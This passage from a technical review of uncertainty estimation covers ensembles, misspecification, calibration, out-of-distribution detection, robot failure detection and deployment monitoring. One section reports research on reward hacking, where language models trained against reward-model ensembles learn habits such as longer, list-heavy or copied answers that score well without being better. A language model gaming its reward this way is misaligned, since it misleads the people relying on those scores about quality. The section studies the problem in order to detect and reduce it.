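Jiménez and colleagues repeated the exercise on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They split the trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seed. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave an average estimate of 0.0083, and its estimate was below the total variance on most test trips (about 80% according to the paper's text, about 70% according to a figure caption). The shortfall was much smaller than on the synthetic curve. Nobody knows the true mean duration of a taxi trip, so this experiment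 is better evidence about variance than about bias.

### How bias turns into apparent noise

The missing bias does not always disappear from the model's output. Networks for regression often predict a mean $\hat{f}$ and a noise variance $s$, and training minimises the loss

$$\frac{(y - \hat{f})^2}{2s} + \frac{\log s}{2}.$$

Hold the predicted mean fixed at some input and ask which $s$ is best. The expected squared residual there is

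$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[(f + \varepsilon - \hat{f})^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (f - \hat{f})^2,$$

because the noise averages to zero. The expected loss is $R/(2s) + (\log s)/2$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-R/(2s^2) + 1/(2s)$, which is zero at $s = R$. The best noise estimate is therefore

$$s = \sigma^2 + (f - \hat{f})^2,$$

the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. (The main text of the paper prints $y$ in place of $f$, which would count the noise twice. Its appendix has the correct version.)

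If the noise variance in the five-member example is 1, each member should learn a noise variance of about 5. The ensemble then estimates aleatoric uncertainty as 5 and epistemic uncertainty as 0.004, when the correct values are 1 and 4. The total is right, so a policy that abstains on high total uncertainty would still treat this prediction as risky. But an engineer who relies on the split would conclude that the error is irreducible noise.

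This only works if the residuals in training resemble those in use. A network that closely fits every training point has small residuals, so it learns a small noise variance even where it predicts new cases poorly. Where this does work, it may be one reason the aleatoric estimate was usually the better guide to regret on CIFAR-10H.

### When no model in the family is right

In *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2023) call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters can produce the true distribution. Bayesian learning then cannot find a correct setting, but it can still leave very little uncertainty about the parameters.

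To see why, compare two parameter settings, both wrong. Each training example changes the logarithm of their posterior ratio by the difference between their log losses on that example. The noise affects both alike on average, so what accumulates is the difference in regret. If the average regrets are $E_1$ and $E_2$, then after $n$ examples

$$\log \frac{p(\theta_1 \mid D)}{p(\theta_2 \mid D)} \approx n(E_2 - E_1) + \log \frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}.$$

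If two settings have regrets of 0.50 and 0.51 and equal prior weights, the posterior odds after 1,000 examples are typically about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the first. Almost all the weight is then on one model, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero, but the regret is still 0.50. The posterior shows which model in the family is best and does not measure how good that model is.

When a straight line is fitted to points on the curve $x^2$, more data reduces the epistemic uncertainty but can't remove the error caused by the line's shape. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $x - 1/6$, which misses the curve at $x = 0$ by one sixth, a squared error of 0.028. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prior is flat, the estimated epistemic variance at that point is about 0.004 after 10 observations and 0.000004 after 10,000.

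In one of two thought experiments, Kato and colleagues consider a model that assumes Gaussian noise when the true noise has heavy tails. Even unlimited data won't lead the model to the true distribution. The size of the error depends on how heavy the tails are. If the noise follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a Gaussian fitted to unlimited data gets the variance right, but it gives an outcome more than four standard deviations from the mean a probability of about 1 in 16,000. All the plausible models agree on that figure, although the true probability is about 1 in 160.

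In the other, a car approaches a fork where the correct paths go left and right. A model that can only output a Gaussian predicts the average and steers between them. Kato and colleagues conclude that an epistemic estimate from such a model cannot capture the danger. That seems right, but the model's noise estimate might capture it. If half the training examples steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right, the predicted standard deviation is 20 degrees, and a system that monitors total uncertainty would have a reason to brake. Under squared loss the regret is zero, because no single number does better than the average, so the harm comes from the loss function, which gives driving between the paths the lowest expected loss.

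Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty includes misspecification. Some define epistemic uncertainty relative to the best model in the chosen family, so an estimate near zero can be correct even when the prediction is badly wrong. Kato and colleagues argue that choosing a larger family tends to reduce bias but makes the best member harder to find, which increases variance, and that practitioners can't yet reliably measure the two. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments.

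### Confidence that is right only on average

A classifier's confidence can match its overall accuracy and still be wrong for every individual case. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.8. Half are about famous people, and it gets 95% of those right. The other half are about obscure people, and it gets 65% of those right. In total 800 answers are correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence equals the share of correct answers.

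Write $s$ for the confidence, $q$ for the true probability that a particular answer is correct, and $c$ for the average of $q$ among all answers with the same confidence. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q - s)^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c - s)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(q - c)^2\right]}_{\text{grouping loss}}.$$

The cross term vanishes because $q$ averages to $c$ at each level of confidence. In the example, the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that even a perfectly calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can have grouping loss.

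An ensemble does not help if none of its members distinguishes the two kinds of question. Every member would give 0.8, so the ensemble's mutual information would be zero. A user who accepts answers with at least a 70% chance of being correct would then accept all 1,000, even though half of them have a lower chance than that.

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) found large variations of this kind in the confidence of language models and proposed calibrating each group separately, which requires knowing the groups. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) developed estimators that find overconfident and underconfident subgroups automatically. It reported substantial grouping loss in question answering, with less in larger models. It also reported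 that using these estimates to decide when a language model should pass a question to a stronger one gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

The effect of instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) is less clear. According to the abstract of *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* in the conference proceedings, it reduces grouping loss, but according to another abstract of the same paper, it makes the problem worse.

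### Estimates that shrink as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagreed less, even though a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, varying the networks' width and the number of training images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, fell as the networks got wider. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with little training data, where they had expected a peak. Monte Carlo dropout gave broadly similar results.

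Wider networks were also somewhat more accurate for a given amount of data, so part of the decline may be justified. The results of another experiment are harder to justify. In it, they trained ten standard ResNet-18 image-recognition networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. With large subsets, misclassified images had clearly higher epistemic estimates than correctly classified ones. With small subsets, the two distributions were nearly the same, so the estimate was least informative about errors when data was scarcest.

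Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed an explanation based on averaging. If the predictions of single models have variance $v$, the averages of independent groups of $M$ models have variance $v/M$. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one network to two groups of twelve. The networks were the same throughout, but the mutual information between groups shrank as the groups grew, because more of the disagreement was between networks in the same group.

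Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network works like such a group, because it averages over many internal units before it produces an output. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. Similarly, in the theory of infinitely wide networks, every random initialisation leads to the same function under certain training conditions. The seed variance, which is all that a deep ensemble measures, would then be zero, but the function would still depend on the dataset and could still be biased.

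To test the hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten smaller models from one wide MNIST network by learning which weights to keep in each. Their mutual information was close to that of a normal ensemble. Results were mixed for large pretrained image models, and the ensembles extracted from ResNets had worse calibration. Kirsch accepts that these findings are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

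Epistemic uncertainty estimates can shrink as a network gets wider without ranking inputs any worse. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing as width increased, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. Shrinkage is a more immediate problem for fixed thresholds. A rule such as "abstain above 0.1 bits", chosen for a small network, may almost never trigger on its larger replacement. By 2026, Jiménez and colleagues were citing this collapse in uncertainty estimates as a known failure of Bayesian deep learning, but the supporting experiments used image classifiers far smaller than current language models.

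### Optimisation against a reward ensemble

On ordinary inputs, a shared error does damage only when a case happens to trigger it. Training a model to get high scores from an ensemble makes such cases much more frequent. Reward models are the best-studied example. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. The language model may learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

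An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different errors. Suppose five members give a bad answer the scores 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.8, and subtracting the standard deviation of 1.6 as a penalty for disagreement gives −0.8. If all five instead give a bad answer a 2, the mean is 2 and there is no disagreement to penalise, so training favours bad answers that all five overrate.

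In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models of up to 3 billion parameters. They pretrained five models from scratch at each size with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on data like their training data, but their scores diverged on the outputs of language models trained for high reward, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

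The ensembles did help. In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of a Reddit post, and either a single reward model or an ensemble picked one. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary output 85.3% of the time when a single model picked, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared a pretraining run, and 90% when they had separate ones. Varying the pretraining therefore helped more than varying the fine-tuning alone.

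But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that even the ensembles with separate pretraining runs rewarded:

- Assistants trained for helpfulness put about half their answers in list form, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data.
- Summarisers trained on human preferences wrote summaries twice as long.
- The same summarisers also copied stretches of the source that were twice as long.
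- Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers, which makes them harder to get wrong.

The humans in the comparisons had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the ensemble members had learned this preference. Training then amplified this preference far beyond anything in the data. The judge had a related weakness because it had learned from the same preference data. PaLM 2, a different language model that had not seen those data, detected more reward hacking. A judge with a different source of information was more useful for finding shared errors than a larger model with the same source.

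Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several of these attempts: ensembles whose members share most of their weights, averages of several models' parameters, and reward models that route each answer to specialised parts. None of these changes guarantees that the remaining errors differ. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models together judged a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but the accuracy of the solutions improved only at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

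### Is the estimate a lower bound?

A natural defence of epistemic estimates is that they are incomplete but still useful as a minimum. Jiménez and colleagues themselves advise people in safety-critical work to treat them as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. For squared error, an exact identity shows how far this works. If $M$ models predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ with average $\bar{f}_M$, then for any true mean $f$

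$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - f)^2 = (\bar{f}_M - f)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar{f}_M)^2.$$

The last term is the epistemic estimate. It is a lower bound on the average regret of the individual members, but not on the regret of the averaged prediction that the user gets. In the example with five members, the identity is 4.004 = 4 + 0.004. If the true mean had been 10 instead of 12, it would have been 0.004 = 0 + 0.004. The spread is the same in both cases and does not constrain the regret of the averaged prediction.

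This also accounts for the odd figures in the table of methods above. The true curve stays between −1 and 1, so always predicting 0 would have a regret of at most 1. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation had average epistemic estimates of 2.1 and 4.2 with 100 training points. The individual networks they sampled must have been very poor, but the averages of those networks had biases similar to the other methods'. As a lower bound on the regret of the averaged prediction, both estimates are far too high. (Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of all the methods fall below the reference, which their own table contradicts.)

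*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) also points out that most methods have settings that directly change how much epistemic uncertainty they report, and that there is no "ground truth" value to check the result against. A bound that changes with the dropout rate or the prior is hard to use as a safety margin.

The defence holds only for high estimates. A high estimate means that the models disagree, so at least some of them must be wrong, which is a good reason to have someone check the prediction. When the estimate is low, the models are about equally good or equally bad, so it gives no reason to skip a check that the stakes would otherwise justify.

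Detecting a shared error requires observed outcomes. Suppose an engineer has 25 held-out cases close to the input where the ensemble predicts 10 and the truth is 12, with a noise variance of 1. The squared residuals average about 5, which noise with a variance of 5 could also produce. The signed residuals average about 2, with a standard error of 0.2, and noise alone would almost never produce an average that far from zero. The check fails if the 25 cases mix errors of opposite sign, as they would on the oscillating curve or among the questions about famous and obscure people. The engineer then has to find smaller regions in which the errors have the same sign, and a model trained on past failures can partly automate that search.

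## Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

When the members of an ensemble share an error, an engineer can find it by comparing their predictions with observed outcomes for similar inputs. Far from the training data there are no such outcomes, and the members may still agree.

Suppose five models learn how a patient's response depends on the dose of a drug. All training doses lie between 0 and 1, where the response equals the dose. Above 1, the true response stays at 1. The models fit straight lines through zero with slopes of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and extend them to higher doses.

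| Dose | Average prediction | True response | Squared error | Variance of the predictions | Distance to the nearest training dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.0018 | 2 |

The disagreement grows ninefold between doses 1 and 3, but the squared error at dose 3 is still more than 2,000 times the disagreement there. The variance formula does not compare the dose with the training doses. As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out, disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the members respond differently to it, and engineers have to check by experiment whether they do.

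Neural networks can behave like these lines. Many use an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. Far enough from the data, each member therefore continues in a straight line. The slopes may differ, but shared architecture and training data can make them similar, and there are no training examples in that region to penalise a wrong slope.

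The last column of the table flags dose 3, but it would have done so even if the true response had kept rising and every prediction had been right.

### Disagreement and distance on new car shapes

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compares an ensemble with a distance-based method. The networks were trained on cars with a sloping rear (fastbacks) to predict air pressure and friction on their surfaces. The tests also included two body styles missing from training, notchbacks and estates. The distance-based method replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process, which compares the network's internal features for an input with learned reference points. Its epistemic estimate grows as the features get farther from those points.

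| Measure | Ensemble of five | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, notchbacks against fastbacks | 0.562 | 0.452 |
| AUROC, estates against fastbacks | 0.883 | 0.684 |
| Increase in pressure error on estates | 35% | 24% |
| Increase in epistemic estimate on estates | 11% | 4% |

Both AUROC rows measure out-of-distribution detection, not error detection. The ensemble did better than the Gaussian process on estates, although it doesn't measure distance. This is possibly because the Gaussian process measures distance between features, which is small if the network gives an estate nearly the same features as a fastback.

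Neither method reliably separated notchbacks from fastbacks. This mattered little, because the pressure error was only about 4% higher on notchbacks. On estate cars, both estimates grew much less than the error did.

In another test, which did not include an ensemble, the networks predicted airflow around wings at angles outside the training range. The Gaussian process separated new angles from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.914, against 0.773 for Monte Carlo dropout. But the Gaussian process's errors at the new angles were typically 4.7 times as large as its total uncertainty implied, even after a correction that had made errors and uncertainty match at familiar angles. Detecting that an input is new is therefore easier than estimating how wrong the prediction is.

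### World models under random actions

A world model predicts how a robot's situation changes after each action, so that a planner can try out actions before the robot takes them. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested whether such models disagree more when their errors are larger.

The main test used five predictors for a simulated running robot called Cheetah. They had different random initialisations but took their features from the same fixed image network. The simulator and the predictors received the same action sequences from the same starting states. Vakalis compared the predictors' disagreement with the error in the features they predicted. The rank correlation was 0.678 when a policy for the running task chose the actions, but only 0.027 with random actions, where the 95% interval (−0.029 to 0.080) included zero.

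A follow-up test varied the starting situations and the actions separately, with four levels of departure from the training data for each. The ranking got worse in both directions. Vakalis then added a support score, which measures the distance from the training data in feature space. The combined score was

$$C = 0.5\,D + 0.5\,S,$$

where $D$ is the percentile of the disagreement and $S$ is the support score. Over the whole grid, $C$ had a rank correlation with the error that was 0.024 higher than that of disagreement alone (95% interval 0.009 to 0.040). That is a real gain but a small one next to the drop from 0.678 to 0.027.

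The gain did not carry over to other kinds of world model. Vakalis kept the formula fixed and applied it to three models from each of two other families:

| World models | Disagreement alone | Equal-weight sum | Support score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The sum ranked errors slightly but reliably worse than disagreement did in both families. This may be partly because the equal weights gave a weak score as much influence as a stronger one. Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and a support score only after a fresh test on the model family in question. The correlations in the table pool inputs near the training data with inputs far from it, so they do not show that disagreement works on the distant inputs. Both transfer tests used the same task, and they rule out only this fixed formula, not every use of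 distance.

Whether the distance is computed on predicted or simulated states also matters. In the main test, the predicted states moved towards the training data and away from the simulator's states, and Vakalis did not establish why. If this happens generally, a distance score computed on predicted states could fall while the error grows, which would be a problem for safety filters that stop a robot when its predicted future looks unfamiliar.

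### Small random changes to a robot policy

Training several copies of a large robot policy is expensive. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead made random changes to the weights of one trained policy. The policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, takes camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction, and it outputs a series of movements. For a selected weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, the $k$-th variant uses

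$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\left(B^{(k)}\right)^{\top}.$$

The entries of $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. Each matrix has only 64 columns, so a variant takes little memory. Lee and Har changed weights in the part of the policy that processes images and language, and kept each variant fixed for a whole attempt at a task.

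The unchanged policy and four variants each predict the next ten movements. The policy uses random noise to generate movements, so all five get the same noise, and any difference between their predictions comes from the weights. The disagreement is the variance across the five predictions, averaged over the ten steps and the seven dimensions of each movement. The failure score is a running average of this disagreement over the five most recent rounds of prediction, and an attempt's score is the highest value reached during it. The robot always executes the unchanged policy's movements.

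Lee and Har ran 500 attempts on each of twelve simulated test suites, which changed the objects' positions or appearance, or their surroundings. They compared disagreement with several other scores, including random network distillation (RND), which measures novelty. RND trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on features from successful attempts on familiar inputs. The trained network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar features. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones.

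| Test | Success rate | Disagreement | Novelty (RND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New positions, spatial tasks | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.815 |
| New positions, object tasks | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.604 |
| New positions, long tasks | 11.0% | 0.852 | 0.614 |
| New surroundings, spatial tasks | 42.2% | 0.823 | 0.927 |
| Changed objects, long tasks | 66.6% | 0.878 | 0.542 |
| Average of all twelve suites | | 0.866 | 0.736 |
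| Real robot, new cup colour | 60% | 0.862 | 0.948 |

Lee and Har do not explain why the AUROC of disagreement ranged from 0.961 to 0.640. A low success rate can't be the whole reason, since the long tasks with new positions had a lower success rate but an AUROC of 0.852. One conjecture is that the policy repeats a memorised movement on the object tasks even after small changes to its weights, so the variants agree on the wrong movement. But in one failure on the spatial tasks, the policy put a bowl where the plate had been during training, and the disagreement score detected that failure. Another conjecture is that successful attempts on the object tasks looked as unusual as failed ones. All five scores in the comparison did poorly on those tasks, which is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't prove it.

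The result also depends on $\sigma$. On the real robot with familiar green cups, the AUROC was 0.75 at $\sigma = 0.1$ but 0.40, worse than chance, at $\sigma = 0.3$. Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, but they chose $\sigma$ using attempts whose outcomes they knew. Variants near one trained policy may also share more of its errors than separately trained policies would.

Changing the weights gave a higher AUROC on all twelve suites than the simplest alternative, which keeps the weights fixed and draws new noise for each prediction. The averages were 0.866 and 0.814, respectively. A noise-based score that measures the entropy of the planned positions averaged 0.843, so much of the useful signal was available without any epistemic estimate.

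On the real robot, the novelty score did best. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely tied to failure with only one task in a fixed setting. The test had 50 attempts, 20 of which failed, so the exact difference is uncertain. Lee and Har did not test a combination of disagreement and novelty.

### The optimal rule with a novelty score

Selective classification with out-of-distribution data is the problem of abstaining both on likely errors and on inputs from a different source. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs at $x$, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of unfamiliar ones, and $R(x)$ the probability that the model's answer is wrong if $x$ is familiar. The penalty is $c_{\text{in}}$ for abstaining on a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for answering an unfamiliar one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for answering a familiar one incorrectly.

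Answering at $x$ contributes

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,R(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

to the expected cost, and abstaining contributes $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. The model should choose the cheaper action at every input. Dividing both costs by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule to abstain where

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,R(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

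*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) replaces the true values in this rule with estimates. It uses one minus the highest class probability for $R(x)$ and a novelty score for the density ratio.

With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, errors on familiar inputs have a weight of 0.7:

| Input | $R$ | $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ | Weighted sum | Action |
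|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.055 | answer |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0.235 | abstain |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.160 | abstain |

A and B have the same estimated risk, so no threshold on $R$ alone can separate them. The novelty term makes the difference.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that under the optimal strategy, whenever the model answers, it gives the same answer as the best classifier for familiar data. It answers inputs on one side of a straight line in the plane of risk and density ratio, abstains on the other side, and may choose at random whether to answer inputs exactly on the line.

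They also prove that a sample of familiar data is not enough to learn the optimal strategy if nothing is known about the distributions. The ratio depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, and the training data contain no information about it. For example, a hospital's archive of adult X-rays is equally consistent with future unfamiliar films coming from children or from a faulty scanner. A distance score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is a guess at the ratio.

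The remedy of Franc and colleagues is to add an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as the stream a model receives in use. Some algebra shows why this helps. If a share $\pi$ of the stream is unfamiliar, its density is $m(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{m(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

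A classifier trained to distinguish stream inputs from training inputs can estimate $m/p_{\text{in}}$. The unknown share $\pi$ only changes the rule's weight and threshold, which an engineer has to choose anyway.

### Novelty is not error

A model can be right on unfamiliar inputs, as it would be if the dose curve had stayed straight. The optimal rule doesn't account for this, because $c_{\text{out}}$ applies to every unfamiliar input the model answers. That makes sense for an input with no right answer, such as a photograph of a cat sent to an X-ray classifier, but less sense for a cup in a new colour, which does have a right answer.

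If only wrong answers do harm, the expected harm of answering an unfamiliar input is $c_{\text{out}}$ times the error rate on such inputs. In Lee and Har's simulations, the robot policy failed in 2.2% of the spatial tasks with changed objects and in 89% of the long tasks with new positions. At 2.2%, the weighted sum for input B falls from 0.235 to 0.039, and the model should answer. Refusing all the spatial tasks with changed objects would have given up 489 successes to avoid 11 failures. At 89%, the sum is 0.213, and the model should abstain.

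Novelty scores also miss errors on familiar inputs. In a test on simulated car crashes, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* found two runs on which the Gaussian process network had 3.5 times the error of the other five. The network's uncertainty was practically the same for both groups. All seven designs lay within the range of the training designs, so a check for unusual designs would have had little to detect.

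The objection therefore rules out treating novelty as a measure of error, but novelty can still help predict errors. Its weight should depend on how often the model fails on the kind of unfamiliar input it will receive, and estimating that rate requires some labelled outcomes.

### Testing a stream of inputs for deterioration

A team that runs a model may care less about one unfamiliar input than about whether overall accuracy has fallen. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to detect such a fall. Its method, D3M, looks for the plausible model that disagrees most with the one in use, because the average plausible model may extrapolate in the same way as the one in use.

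D3M has three steps:

1. **Train.** A network learns the task with a Bayesian last layer, from which D3M can sample many alternative sets of predictions. The average prediction is the one in use.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws many batches of familiar inputs that were not in the training data. For each batch, it computes how often each sampled set differs from the average prediction, and it records the highest of these rates.
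3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. It raises an alarm if the value is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded ones.

If that percentile is 0.16 and a batch of 50 new inputs has a maximum of 13 disagreements, the rate is 0.26 and D3M raises an alarm. About one in ten batches of familiar inputs would trigger a false alarm. Sampling only the last layer gives little variety, so Nguyen and colleagues draw each label at random according to the predicted probabilities instead of taking the most likely one.

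D3M was tested on three datasets where the model was known to be less accurate on the new data. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of small photographs | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

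On the tissue slides, a monitor based on an ordinary deep ensemble detected only 14% of batches of 10, but it did slightly better than D3M on photographs in batches of 20. Detectron, an earlier method that trains new models to disagree, had a higher detection rate than D3M in six of the nine settings. However, it needs the original training data while the model is in use, which privacy rules may forbid. D3M's results on the heart records varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for batches of 50.

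A monitor should not raise an alarm when the data change but accuracy does not. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths in hospital, then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with more patients of other ages, performance fell and D3M detected the drop.

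The theory covers two-class problems and assumes that the true rule linking inputs to labels has not changed and belongs to the model family. Under these assumptions, if accuracy falls on the new inputs, at least one model that fits the familiar data must disagree with the model in use more often than before, because the true rule is such a model.

Growing disagreement does not prove that accuracy has fallen. In the dose example, a curve that bends at 1 and a line that continues fit the training data equally well, and they disagree at dose 3 whichever of them is right. According to Nguyen and colleagues, growing disagreement would imply deterioration if the disagreement rate rose by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed on familiar data and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities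 that the old and new distributions give to any set of inputs. But the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so the rate can't rise by more than $\kappa$, and the condition can't hold for any real shift. An alarm means that accuracy has become uncertain, and someone still has to label some of the new inputs to find out whether it has fallen.

D3M can also miss a deterioration. When two models disagree on a two-class problem, one of them must be wrong, so two models that each have an error rate of at most 15% on familiar data can disagree on up to 30% of it. The largest disagreement on new data may then be no higher than on familiar data, even though accuracy has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case D3M's detection rate is only of the same order as its false alarm rate, however many inputs it receives. A more accurate model makes such misses less likely, because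 models with an error limit of 2% can disagree on at most 4% of familiar data.

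## When a second signal adds information, and how to combine the two

A second signal reduces errors only if it detects some that the first signal misses, and a good record alone doesn't show that it does. Suppose a model makes 200 predictions on hard inputs and 800 on easy ones. The first signal, an uncertainty score, is high for the hard inputs and low for the easy ones. The second signal flags half the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones, whether or not the model's prediction is right.

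| Inputs | Errors | Errors flagged | Correct | Correct flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Easy | 20 | 1 | 780 | 39 |
| All | 100 | 41 | 900 | 99 |

The second signal adds no information to the uncertainty score, even though it flags 41% of the errors and only 11% of the correct predictions over all inputs. Among the hard inputs, it flags half of the errors and half of the correct predictions, and among the easy inputs, it flags 5% of each.

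### The test for added information

Write $E$ for an error, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two scores. The second signal adds information if, for some of the inputs,

$$P(E \mid s_1, s_2) \neq P(E \mid s_1).$$

A second score adds information only if it separates errors from correct predictions among inputs with the same first score. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2013), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved the corresponding result for medical risk models that gain a new predictor. The new predictor can improve performance if it changes the probability of the outcome for some patients, but not if the probability stays the same for everyone. In course slides, Kerr (2023) lists conditions equivalent to the probabilities being equal, including an unchanged AUROC and an unchanged ROC curve. For error detection, the ROC curve plots the share of errors caught against the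 share of correct predictions flagged.

A simple way to check whether the second score adds information is to group labelled predictions with similar first scores and compare the second scores of errors and correct predictions within each group. A logistic regression does this in one step by modelling the log-odds of an error as $\beta_0 + \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2$ and testing whether $\beta_2$ is zero. The regression can mislead if the log-odds aren't linear in $s_1$, because the second score may then get a non-zero weight just by compensating for the curvature.

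Pepe and colleagues recommend testing for this association once and then estimating the size of the improvement, instead of running a separate significance test on each performance measure. With enough labelled predictions, even a gain too small to be useful becomes statistically significant.

A signal can also meet the condition even if it is useless by itself. Suppose a model is equally accurate on pictures from two cameras, but one camera raises every uncertainty score by 0.2. Knowing which camera took a picture doesn't help predict errors on its own, but it lets us subtract 0.2 from that camera's scores, which improves the ranking of pictures by risk of error.

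### Adding up the log-odds

*Combining several screening tests* (McIntosh and Pepe, 2002) shows that setting a threshold on the probability of disease given all the markers detects at least as many cases as any other rule for combining them with the same false alarm rate. By the same reasoning, a model should abstain when the probability of a prediction error given both signals, $P(E \mid s_1, s_2)$, is above a threshold.

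To see why, divide the plane of the two scores into small cells. Abstaining on a cell catches the errors in it, at the price of the correct predictions in it. With a fixed budget of false alarms, one should start with the cells that contain the most errors per correct prediction. That is the order of $P(E \mid s_1, s_2)$. (This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.)

Write $C$ for a correct prediction. Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of an error as

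$$\log \frac{P(E \mid s_1, s_2)}{P(C \mid s_1, s_2)} = \log \frac{P(E)}{P(C)} + \log \frac{p(s_1, s_2 \mid E)}{p(s_1, s_2 \mid C)}.$$

If the scores are independent given correctness, the last term splits into one log-likelihood ratio per signal:

$$\log \frac{p(s_1 \mid E)}{p(s_1 \mid C)} + \log \frac{p(s_2 \mid E)}{p(s_2 \mid C)}.$$

Two signals are independent given correctness if one score carries no information about the other among the errors, and the same holds among the correct predictions. Two useful signals will still be correlated over all inputs, because both tend to be higher on errors.

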